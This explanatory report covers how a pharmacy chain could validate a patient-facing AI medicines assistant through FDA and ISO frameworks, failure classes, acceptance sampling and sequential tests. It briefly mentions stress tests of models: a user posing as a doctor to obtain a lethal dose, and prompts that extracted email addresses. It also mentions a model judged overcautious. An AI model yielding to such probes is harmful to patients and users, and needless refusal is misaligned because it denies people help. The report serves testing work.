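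The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long enforced a similar rule, 21 CFR 820.75, for processes whose results could not be fully verified by later inspection and testing. On February 2, 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation replaced that rule and adopted ISO 13485 as the core of the US requirements. Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda* describes the change as a major step toward global harmonization.

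The new wording is slightly wider because it also covers output that a firm could verify but doesn't, which is the pharmacy's situation. A pharmacist could read all 50,000 conversations a month, but at three minutes each that would take 2,500 hours and cost $175,000 at $70 an hour. The expected loss from serious failures was only $50,000. Under Hand's formula the chain can leave most answers unread, but by the logic of the ISO clause it then needs some proof that the process behind them works.

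The clause governs how firms manufacture devices, so it does not bind the chain directly. Even for software that is a medical device, design validation falls under a different part of the standard. But a plaintiff's expert could point to process validation as a well-known method for handling outputs that cannot all be checked.

### Installation, operation and performance

Device makers usually validate a process in three stages. The first, installation qualification, checks that the equipment matches its approved specification. For a heat sealer, that means checking that it is the right machine, is wired correctly and has a calibrated thermometer. For the assistant, an engineer would record the model version, temperature setting, instructions, edition of the drug leaflets, connected databases and active filters, and compare them with an approved list.

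This work answers an obvious question in cross-examination, whether the chain released the same system it tested. If the tests ran in March with a dose filter on and the April release had the filter off, 10,000 clean results would be weak evidence about the April release. The evidence is weaker when the vendor hosts the model, since the chain can record only the version name that the vendor reports.

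Operational qualification finds the limits within which the process works. Engineers run the sealer at its hottest and coolest permitted settings and check that the pouches still hold. The chain could similarly test the model with very long conversations, patients who take 15 drugs, misspelt drug names and prescription lookups that time out. If dosing errors climbed after 30 messages, the chain could end each conversation at 20 messages and hand the patient to a person.

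Performance qualification shows that the whole process keeps working under ordinary conditions, with the usual operators and materials. The chain would test the finished assistant with questions drawn from its operational profile, on the production servers and at normal traffic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching alone can change a model's outputs, so a test on an idle server may not represent how the assistant behaves on a busy one.

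### Where a model is unlike a heat sealer

An engineer can measure a seal's strength against a narrow specification. Suppose every seal must withstand 5 newtons, and 30 test seals average 10 newtons with a standard deviation of 1. The limit is five standard deviations below the average, so if the strengths follow a bell curve, fewer than one seal in a million should fail. A grader marks a model's answer about ibuprofen as pass or fail instead of measuring it on a scale, and 30 passes in a row would rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

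Seal strength also tends to change smoothly with temperature, so good results at both ends of the range are decent evidence about the middle. The batching experiments showed that a model's behavior can't be assumed to change smoothly, so an engineer who tests a model only at its extremes can't infer how it behaves between them.

A manufacturer can buy film to a specification and reject a bad roll, but patients can type anything into a generative AI device. One FDA document on generative AI products describes "unbounded outputs for a set of inputs". Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency acknowledged in August 2026 that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the traditional way.

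Conversations add a problem that packaging does not have. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms through FDA review, points out that a new model may respond differently, which changes what the user says next. Suppose the old assistant always asked for a child's weight, so the saved transcripts contain the parent's reply, "12 kilos". If the new version doesn't ask, replaying those transcripts will give it the weight anyway and hide the fault. The chain may need fresh conversations after a major update, and these cost more than rerunning a fixed set of questions.

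The chain also has no existing specification to test against, so it must write one. Device makers use a separate standard to work out what their specifications should include.

### From intended use to residual risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing medical device risks. Under it, a manufacturer starts with the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. The pharmacy's assistant might be meant for adults asking about their own prescriptions, but parents will ask about their children's.

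The next step is to identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the hazardous situations in which someone is exposed to them. A wrong dose on a server hurts nobody. The hazardous situation arises when a parent reads it with the bottle in hand. The harm is the overdose, and the manufacturer estimates how severe it would be and how probable it is. The probability often splits into two parts:

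P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in one conversation in 5,000, and only one such error in 20 injures someone, because most patients notice the mistake or check the label. The probability of injury is then 1 in 100,000 per conversation, or about six injuries a year. Testing the model can improve the estimate of P₁, but P₂ depends on how patients respond to errors, so the chain would have to estimate it from other evidence, such as its own incident reports.

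The manufacturer should then choose controls in a set order, first trying to make the design itself safer, then adding protective measures, and only then relying on warnings and training. The chain could have the assistant copy doses from a reference table instead of composing them, then add a filter that blocks any dose above the listed maximum. A line telling patients to check with their doctor comes last, which fits the doubts about disclaimers that followed *Walters*.

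One company seems to have taken the first option. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the UpDoc software that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. Yet in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised was a generative AI device. Both accounts could be true if the FDA does not count a device as generative when a fixed protocol makes the clinical decisions. That would suggest a firm can reduce its validation problem by giving the model less to decide.

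After adding a control, the manufacturer checks that it works and that it has not created new risks, such as leaving patients without advice they need. ISO 14971 does not specify an acceptable level for the risk that remains, called the residual risk, so the manufacturer sets its own criteria. If a residual risk exceeds them and further controls are not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the device's medical benefits.

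### Three classes of failure

For the pharmacy, this work could produce a table like the one below. The numbers here are invented, but in a real table each should have a reason behind it.

| Class | What counts as a failure | Limit | Failures a month at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Following the answer could cause death, a hospital stay or lasting injury: a dose at least five times the reference amount, a missed dangerous drug combination, no urgent referral after an overdose | 1 in 10,000 conversations | 5 |
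| Moderate | Following it could cause temporary harm or needless treatment: a smaller dosing error, sending someone with mild nausea to an emergency department | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Minor | The answer is wrong or unhelpful but unlikely to hurt anyone: refusing to say whether to take a tablet with food | 1 in 50 | 1,000 |

The definitions should be specific enough for two pharmacists to grade the same answer alike. They would disagree about "a dangerous dose", but they can check "five times the reference amount" in a book. A few drugs would need a lower threshold. For example, patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them.

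The limit for serious failures comes from working backwards through P₁ and P₂. The assistant handles 600,000 conversations a year. If one serious failure in 20 injures someone, and the chain decides that it cannot justify more than three such injuries a year, the highest tolerable failure rate is

3 ÷ (600,000 × 0.05) = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. It is uncomfortable to write down a number of injuries, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly read it aloud. But a chain that releases the assistant accepts some number whether or not it writes one down, and the written version at least shows that somebody thought about it. The estimate of one in 20 deserves as much scrutiny as the limit. If the true figure were one in five, the same failure rate would injure 12 people a year.

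Meeting the limit would not prove that the chain took reasonable care. At five serious failures a month, the chain did not have to pay for a second $20,000 review under Hand's formula. But if a $2,000 filter could also halve those failures, the chain should buy it even though the assistant already meets the limit.

An overall limit can also hide a dangerous concentration of failures in one type of question. Suppose questions about children's doses make up 2% of the traffic, or 1,000 conversations a month. If all five serious failures occurred in those conversations, the assistant would meet the overall limit while failing in one of every 200 conversations about children's doses. The chain needs to either set a separate limit for these questions or send them to a pharmacist.

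A limit is incomplete unless the chain also specifies how confident it must be that the true rate is below that limit. The required confidence determines how many conversations the test needs, which is calculated separately.

### Why the limits should be older than the results

Suppose the chain tests 20,000 conversations and finds four serious failures, or one in 5,000, which is twice the limit. When the team reviews the four, someone argues that two should be reclassified as moderate because the patient would surely have noticed that the dose was absurd. That leaves two serious failures in 20,000, and the assistant passes. The team may be right about both cases, but nobody checked whether any moderate failures should be reclassified as serious, so the review could only lower the count.

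The same thing happens with whole definitions. Say there are five plausible ways to define a serious failure, and an unsafe assistant would have a 5% chance of passing under each. If the results were independent, a team that could choose its definition after seeing them would have a 23% chance of finding one that the assistant passes (1 − 0.95⁵). Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

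The chain avoids this by fixing the classes, limits and grading instructions before the test and keeping a dated copy that nobody can edit unnoticed. The date also helps in court. If the chain set a limit in February and ran the test in March, the dated copy is evidence that it chose the limit before it knew which answer would be convenient.

The chain should be free to fix a definition that turns out to be wrong, but it should keep the old version, record who changed it and why, and run the revised test on new conversations. Otherwise it invites an allegation like the one OpenAI faces in *Raine*, that it abandoned a plan when the plan interfered with a launch.

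### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, contains the most detailed official thinking on how to test this kind of product. It is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA says the paper does not set out what evidence the agency expects in future applications, or consider whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

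The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving non-directive information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin is high, even though both functions only give information.

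Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, reasoning that errors are more likely to cause harm when there is less human oversight. The comparison seems right for P₂, the chance that an error hurts someone. But the independence axis doesn't measure P₁, how often the model errs, so the tests must measure it.

The pharmacy's assistant would score fairly high because "Take two tablets now" directs an action and the reader is a patient. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The agency also raises the possibility that a chat becomes more directive as it goes on, and that sending too many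 people for urgent care is a safety problem, as is sending too few. The pharmacy's table therefore lists a needless trip to an emergency department as a moderate failure.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to part of this. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier just because a patient uses it, and to look at the safeguards between the output and the clinical decision. This is a fair point about an app that collects questions for a patient's next appointment, but it does little to help the pharmacy, whose patients may take the tablets within a minute of reading the answer.

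### Ten things to test

The FDA's approach to evaluation before release borrows from how medicine trains and licenses doctors, which doesn't involve testing students on every case they might see. The paper proposes benchmarking, which means running standard non-clinical tests in large numbers, across ten elements. A firm chooses among the elements according to the device's use and risk. Innolitics lists all ten, and the right-hand column below adds a test that the pharmacy might run for each.

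| Element | A possible test for the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A patient mentions in passing that they took 20 paracetamol tablets |
| Staying within scope | A user claims to be a doctor and asks for a lethal dose; a routine question checks for needless refusal |
| Calibration and deferral | Two current guidelines disagree about an interaction |
| Clinical knowledge | A patient on lisinopril asks about ibuprofen |
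| Gathering information | A parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight |
| Quantitative analysis | The answer requires converting milligrams to millilitres |
| Communication | Readers with low health literacy explain the answer in their own words |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Testers ask one question 20 times, then reword it, then ask it late in a long chat |
| Subgroup performance | Patients ask the same questions in Spanish |
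| Agentic skills, for models that use tools | The prescription lookup times out, and the assistant must not assume that the patient takes nothing else |

The robustness element deals most directly with nondeterminism, because it includes repeated runs of the same input. Good scores on public tests are weaker evidence than they look because, as the FDA notes, the model may have seen the questions in training, the tests may have become too easy, or the test cases may not resemble the device's patients. The FDA also wants firms to set methods and acceptance criteria in advance and to use graders, whether human or language model, that are independent of both the firm and the model's developer.

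Under the FDA's proposal, firms would test the finished device as configured for real use. The law firm WSGR concludes that results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to be enough, because instructions, retrieved documents, filters and the user interface all affect performance. So the vendor's impressive exam scores cannot replace tests of the pharmacy's own assistant.

### Five ways to confirm the results

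Benchmarks can miss what happens when real people use a device, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five forms, roughly in order of rigour and of how far they expose patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the firm runs the device on past inputs from real patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside live care but nobody acts on its outputs.
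3. Trained actors play patients and hold whole conversations with the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, the firm follows patients from the start, sometimes after assigning them at random to the device or to ordinary care.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. The pharmacy could use shadow deployment, in which the assistant drafts an answer to each question that reaches the phone line while a pharmacist gives the real one. This costs little and harms nobody, but the caller responds to the pharmacist, so after the first exchange the assistant is drafting replies in a conversation shaped by the pharmacist's answers. Actors playing callers can respond to the assistant itself, though they may not write like a frightened parent at midnight. The chain would do better to use both methods than to do twice as much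 of either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be reliable enough, which suggests that firms can't yet tell.

### Comparing the assistant with a pharmacist

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA is considering whether to judge devices against clinicians. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible benchmarks from the FDA's paper: a panel of qualified clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" and "a median clinician in practice".

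Whether an assistant is compared with a typical pharmacist or with a panel can change the result. Suppose five pharmacists each get a hard question about interactions wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of the five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would do much better than the typical pharmacist but much worse than the panel. In practice, pharmacists share training and textbooks, so their mistakes overlap and the panel's advantage over a single pharmacist would be smaller.

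Comparing an assistant with the median clinician is similar to what negligence law does, since courts generally judge professionals against competent peers rather than a committee. But Selbst's objection to averages applies here too, because an assistant could match the median pharmacist overall while making mistakes that no pharmacist would make. Grading the mistakes of both by severity class would help.

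The comparison would not help much with the rarest failures. If the chain gave the same 2,000 questions to its pharmacists and its assistant, and each made a serious error once in 10,000 questions, the expected number of serious errors would be 0.2 for each, and both would probably make none. The comparison can show that the assistant makes fewer moderate and minor errors, but for serious ones the chain would need either a much larger test or an absolute limit.

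According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether firms should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, including delayed care or none, and notes that the right thing to measure may be the clinician and device together. At midnight, the alternative to the pharmacy's assistant may be a recorded message telling callers to try again at eight. The chain could fairly count that in the assistant's favour when weighing benefits against residual risk, but the argument would be weak at noon, when a pharmacist is 10 metres away.

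### What the FDA has not settled

The FDA asks the public how firms should choose sample sizes and endpoints, but does not answer the question itself. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper does not match the regions of the risk grid to particular tests or to the three existing medical device classes. The FDA's paper also does not specify which functions are devices, so the pharmacy cannot be sure whether any eventual guidance would cover its assistant.

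Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs, the written requirements that a device must meet, for a device whose outputs vary. Acceptance criteria should come from these inputs, and Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. That seems right for a negligence defence. A firm can carefully run all ten kinds of benchmark and still have no good answer when a lawyer asks why it thought one serious error in 10,000 was acceptable. The firm could work backwards from injuries, as in the pharmacy example, but that depends on an estimate of P₂ and a judgment about tolerable harm that the FDA has not endorsed.

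Firms may wait a long time for firmer guidance from the FDA. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would change how much a firm must prove at the start.

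The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is unfinished too. In January 2025 the agency published a draft that covers marketing applications and managing a device throughout its life. It put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 but did not finish it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. A chain that follows the 2025 guidance now should record that it used a draft, and recheck its test plan when the final version appears.

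## How many trials a release decision needs

The FDA has asked the public how large a test of a generative AI device should be. Almost a century ago, factory engineers worked out how to answer that question for their own products using acceptance sampling, which means deciding whether to accept a whole batch or system from the failures in a random sample. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables for it in the early 1930s, while Dodge worked at Bell Laboratories, and published them in 1940, according to Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*. The US military used the method on bullets during the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and testing none could have ended in disaster on the battlefield, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency.

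Under the simplest plan, inspectors test a sample of n items and accept the batch, or lot, if no more than c of them fail. For the pharmacy, each trial is a whole test conversation drawn from its operational profile, and the lot is every conversation the assistant will have after release. The calculations below assume that the trials are independent and the graders make no mistakes, although both assumptions are doubtful for language models.

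The consumer's risk is the chance that a sampling plan passes a bad lot, and the producer's risk is the chance that it fails a good one. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1% to 20% for each. The National Academies point out that the two errors are not equally bad, so choosing these values raises serious questions of social policy. They suspect that some organisations have no formal sampling plan because they are reluctant to face those questions.

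An operating characteristic curve shows both risks by plotting a system's chance of passing the test plan against its true failure rate.

### A limit for many lots and a limit for one system

The most widely used sampling tables come from MIL-STD-105, a former US military purchasing standard, and its international counterpart, ISO 2859-1. Buyers choose a sampling plan by setting an acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest average defect rate they consider satisfactory. Under the definitions in *7 CFR Part 43* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a lot exactly at the AQL passes about 95% of the time.

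An AQL assures the supplier that a product meeting it will usually pass, but it is a poor safety limit for a single system. Suppose the pharmacy chain sets an AQL of 0.1% for serious failures and tests 50 conversations, allowing no serious failures. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% passes 95% of the time, as it should. But an assistant with a rate of 1%, which means 500 serious failures a month, passes 61% of the time. The test rejects an assistant 95% of the time only if its failure rate is at least about 5.8%, or 2,900 serious failures a month.

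In a factory this leniency does less harm, because the supplier keeps sending lots. A supplier with a 1% defect rate would have about 40% of its lots rejected under the same plan, which is expensive, and the military tables also call for tighter inspection after repeated rejections. *Considerations in the Use of Sampling Plans for Effecting Compliance* (Broussalian, Farrar and colleagues, 1975) explains that such schemes work through this economic pressure and assume that the buyer inspects every lot in a continuous series. They do not protect the buyer directly. For a single lot, Broussalian and colleagues considered it more appropriate to start from the lot tolerance percent defective, the worst quality an individual lot can have and still be acceptable.

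The pharmacy chain is releasing one assistant, and if it passes by luck, it may not be tested again before patients use it. So the chain should first decide what failure rate would be unacceptable, then choose a test plan that an assistant with that failure rate would rarely pass.

Passing the test would still not settle a lawsuit. Broussalian and colleagues warned against defining a good lot as one that passes the sampling procedure, because the procedure sometimes passes bad lots and fails good ones. They added that following a prescribed plan does not necessarily exempt a manufacturer from civil liability, and they left that question to the courts. A pharmacy chain that passed its own test would still have to explain why it didn't buy a cheap filter.

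### The zero-failure rule

The easiest plan to calculate permits no failures. If each conversation fails with probability p, and the conversations are independent, the chance that all n pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chain wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is exactly at its limit. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% limit, the answer is 298.07, which rounds up to 299 conversations. The last column below assumes, as before, that a pharmacist spends three minutes on each conversation at $70 an hour, which costs $3.50 per conversation.

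| Limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at the limit | Straight passes needed | Approximate cost of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 299 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2,995 | $10,500 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 29,956 | $105,000 |

By the rule of three, the number of straight passes, n, needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p is about 3/p. This works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Equivalently, after n straight passes, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An upper confidence bound is a limit calculated from test results by a method that gives a value below the true failure rate no more than a stated share of the time, here 5%.

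The chain had set its limit for serious failures at one in 10,000, so it needs 29,956 clean conversations. A clean run of 2,995 is still compatible with up to 50 serious failures a month, ten times the limit, though it might well impress a jury. The assistant may be nearly perfect, but the chain hasn't tested enough to know.

A court could also easily misread "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the assistant meets the limit. That chance also depends on how good such assistants usually are, which the test doesn't measure. A defendant also can't argue that 50% confidence is enough because civil cases are decided on what is more likely than not. At 50% confidence, the chain would need only 693 clean conversations to claim a 0.1% limit, but an assistant failing at exactly that rate would pass the test half the time.

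Whether reasonable care requires the $105,000 test depends partly on how long the result stays useful. An assistant that fails at 0.02% has five more serious failures a month than one at the limit, which cost $25,000 at $5,000 each. If the test revealed the problem and the chain could fix it cheaply, the test would pay for itself in a little over four months. If the vendor replaced the model every month, the chain would have to repeat the test each time, and the test would no longer be justified under Hand's formula. The chain would then need cheaper grading or other evidence about rare failures.

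### Plans that give a good assistant a fair chance

The zero-failure rule needs the fewest conversations of any fixed plan with the same consumer's risk, but it rejects many good systems. Suppose the chain can only test against a 0.1% limit for now, and the assistant's true rate of serious failures is 0.02%, a fifth of that limit. The chance that it gets through 2,995 conversations without a serious failure is 0.9998²⁹⁹⁵, or about 55%, so the chain would reject it almost half the time.

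The remedy is to test more conversations and permit a few failures. The table compares the operating characteristic curves of three plans. Each number is the chance that the assistant passes.

| True failure rate | Failures a month | 2,995 trials, none permitted | 6,300 trials, two permitted | 9,150 trials, four permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 74% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 55% | 87% | 96% |
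| 0.05% | 25 | 22% | 39% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

All three plans are equally strict toward an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.02% passes about 87% of the time with 6,300 conversations and two permitted failures, instead of 55%. Grading the extra 3,300 conversations costs about $11,600. The chain may decide this is worth the money, since with the smaller test it could easily delay a sound product or waste weeks looking for a fault that isn't there.

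At the limit, a plan that permits two failures in 6,300 conversations protects patients as well as one that permits none in 2,995. The operating characteristic curve shows this, and it is the best reply to a plaintiff's lawyer, who may find it damning that the plan "permitted" two dangerous answers. The chain must still investigate the two failures. If both involve the same drug, the chain now knows about a specific danger, and passing the test does not excuse leaving it in place.

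None of these plans could show that an assistant meets the chain's own limit of 0.01%. An assistant with a rate of 0.02%, twice that limit, would still pass the third plan 96% of the time.

### When some conversations fail

Acceptance sampling gives a decision, and NIST stresses that its main purpose is not to estimate quality. A court will probably want an estimate as well. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, provides one for any number of failures. If k of n conversations fail, the upper bound is the value of p for which

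Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is p. The method raises p until that chance falls to 5%. When k is zero, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) solves the equation, so even a small chain can easily do the calculation.

In the test described earlier, the chain found four serious failures in 20,000 conversations. The observed rate is 0.02%, but the upper bound is about 0.046%, or 23 serious failures a month. Even if the team was right to reclassify two of the failures as moderate, the bound would be about 0.031%, three times the limit. The test was therefore too small to show at 95% confidence that the assistant met the limit.

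An evidence file should report the number of failures, the number of conversations and the resulting bound on the failure rate. If it reports only a pass, or a rate without a sample size, a judge cannot tell whether the system is good or the test was too small to reveal its failures.

### Testing until the answer is clear

A fixed plan can waste effort. If three of the first 50 conversations contain dangerous doses, grading the other 6,250 has little point. A sequential plan lets the chain check the score after every conversation and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. In its standard on sequential plans, ISO (2006) notes that they have the smallest average sample size of any plan with similar statistical properties. ISO also says that plans like those in ISO 2859-1 can require prohibitively large samples for high-quality products, and that some users respond by tolerating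 more wrong decisions or giving up acceptance sampling.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard sequential test, known as the sequential probability ratio test. RAC, a reliability centre run for the US Department of Defense, sets out the steps for pass/fail data. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate, p₀, an unacceptable one, p₁, and the tolerable risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times as likely the results so far would be under p₁ as under p₀.

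Let the good rate be 0.02%, the bad rate 0.1%, and both risks 5%. It is easiest to keep a running score of the logarithm of that ratio:

- Each pass changes the score by ln(0.999/0.9998), or about −0.0008.
- Each failure changes it by ln(0.001/0.0002), or about +1.609.
- The chain accepts the assistant when the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944.
- It rejects the assistant when the score rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or +2.944.

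If nothing fails, the chain accepts the assistant after 3,679 straight passes. One failure adds about 2,011 conversations, so an assistant that fails once has to reach 5,690. The chain rejects the assistant if it fails twice in the first 344 conversations. In RAC's example, which involves much less reliable equipment and compares failure rates of about 10% and 18%, the tester can accept after 20 straight passes. Most of the pharmacy's 3,679 conversations are needed because the failures it is testing for are rare.

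An assistant with a true rate of 0.02% needs about 5,700 conversations on average under this plan, compared with 9,150 under the fixed plan with similar risks. The saving isn't guaranteed, because in about 14% of tests the same assistant's score would still be between the two boundaries after 9,150 conversations. The chain should decide before testing how long it will continue and what it will do if there is still no answer by then, so that it doesn't have to decide during a close test with a launch date approaching.

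### Testing until the answer is yes

The 5% risk applies to one attempt. Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly 0.1%, and a team keeps repeating the test of 2,995 conversations until it gets a clean run. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so after k attempts the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

That is 40% after ten attempts and 51% after 14. If the team never gives up, it will eventually succeed.

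Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of conversations, and a team testing it starts over after each failure until it gets 2,995 conversations in a row without one. This will take about 19,000 conversations on average, including about 19 failures. If the team saves only the last attempt, its file will show no failures, even though the full record would show a failure rate of about 0.1%.

A fair plan can allow repeat attempts if the team accounts for them in advance by running more trials in each attempt. If passing an attempt requires zero failures, two attempts of 3,688 conversations each carry a combined consumer's risk of just under 5%. Before the first attempt begins, the team needs to write down that it will make at most two.

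Extending a failed test causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a team plans to run 2,995 conversations with no failures permitted, sees one failure, and extends the test to about 4,740 conversations with one failure permitted. Each plan alone has a 5% consumer's risk, but together they give an assistant at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing. Another extension, to about 6,300 conversations with two failures permitted, raises that chance to 9.4%. Wald's test requires 3,679 conversations without a failure, instead of 2,995, partly because it also allows an assistant to pass later after some failures.

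The same thing can happen without dishonesty. A team sees a failure, rewrites one line of the assistant's instructions and tests again. The new test is a fair trial of a better assistant if the rewrite fixed the fault, but if it made no difference, the team has taken another 5% chance. After several rounds, nobody may be able to tell which happened unless the team recorded each change and tested separately whether it removed the fault.

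A court ruled on this behaviour in drug manufacturing in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993). The government sought an injunction against a generic drug maker that had discarded failing laboratory results when a later test passed. Judge Wolin of the federal District Court in New Jersey held that retesting could not continue "ad infinitum". The firm's procedure had to set in advance when testing would end, and the firm had to reject the batch if the results were unsatisfactory by then.

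Judge Wolin disagreed with the government's strictest position, that a batch must always be rejected after one unexplained failing result. He allowed retesting when the laboratory had made an error, or when an investigation could not find the cause. But the firm had to investigate first and keep a written record. If it then used past batches to show that its process was sound, it had to include failing results it could not explain.

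This ruling concerned drug manufacturing rules, so it does not bind a court deciding whether a pharmacy chain was negligent, but a plaintiff can still cite it as an example of what a judge regarded as sound testing. The argument for keeping failed results is even stronger for a nondeterministic model than for a tablet. A chemist's bad reading may come from a faulty instrument, and a good second reading is some evidence that it did. When an assistant recommends a tenfold overdose, the transcript records the failure directly, and a safe answer on the next run does little to discount it, as in *Walters*, where the false accusation did not recur.

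The chain could justify excluding a conversation if the test itself went wrong, for example because an engineer connected the wrong version of the assistant. It should keep the transcript and record the reason for the exclusion, preferably as given by someone who doesn't know whether the conversation passed.

The District Court also warned that averages can conceal failures. Three readings of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which is inside a permitted range of 90 to 110, although two of the three are outside it. The pharmacy would conceal failures in the same way if it asked each question five times and graded only the majority answer. If the assistant gives a dangerous dose in one run out of five, the majority answer will be safe about 94% of the time, but a patient who receives a single answer has a 20% chance of getting a dangerous dose.

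Several records would make selective testing hard to hide. The dated test plan should state the sample size, the permitted failures, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. The test software should number every run when it starts, so that an abandoned run leaves either a record or a gap in the numbering. Each run should identify the version it tested. If the vendor charges by use, its invoices, which the chain doesn't control, will also cover the discarded runs. The chain would then have difficulty explaining to a jury why it was billed for 19,000 conversations but reported on only 2,995.

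### Certificates for language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to language models, which they call certification. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such tests. The tester describes the possible situations as a graph, a set of items with links between them, and the program turns a random part of the graph into a prompt. One test uses a medical graph that links drugs to the diseases they treat and the diseases that make them dangerous. A grading tool marks each result, and the software calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval. The tester can count a whole conversation as one trial that passes only if every answer is safe, and the pharmacy should do the same.

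For an evidence file, the main advantage of generating test questions with a program is that the program records exactly which questions the tester could have drawn and with what probability. An opposing expert can rerun the program and check it much more easily than a claim like "We tested 3,000 realistic questions."

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that interpret images, using 200 simulated driving scenes for each task. In one task, the road was always clear for a right turn, and the model had to say whether a turn was possible. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, had a 95% interval of 78% to 88% correct in clear weather. In heavy rain, it was right only 6% of the time, with an interval of 3% to 10%.

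Two hundred trials were enough to show that something was badly wrong, but they would be far too few to show that the pharmacy's assistant was safe, because 200 straight passes rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, or roughly 740 failures a month. The bound is 1.8% if the tester uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% risk at each end, so a report should state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided. The rain result also depends heavily on the definition of failure. In the example Chaudhary and colleagues print, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. They call the result a critical safety risk, but that answer looks more like excessive caution than danger.

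Their privacy test shows how much a certificate can depend on the model's settings. They tried to make two small models reveal email addresses, using 50 prompts in each of ten tests. When they took one output per prompt at the default settings, the models protected the address with a probability of 94% to 99%. They then used a tool that bounds the probability across all possible outputs, and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. A deployer who certifies an assistant at one temperature and releases it at another can't assume the certificate still applies.

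*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test. The method assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the model, which is sensible for safety. In this method, a "type I error" means certifying an unsafe model, whereas in NIST's account of factory sampling it means rejecting a good lot. A type I error rate of 5% in a test report could therefore refer to either mistake, so the report should specify which one.

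Much of Feng and colleagues' work is about correcting for graders' mistakes. Their main example uses a failure limit of 25%, which a pharmacy would never accept for dangerous doses. Their examples show how to do the calculation, but the sample sizes in them don't show how much testing a medicines assistant needs.

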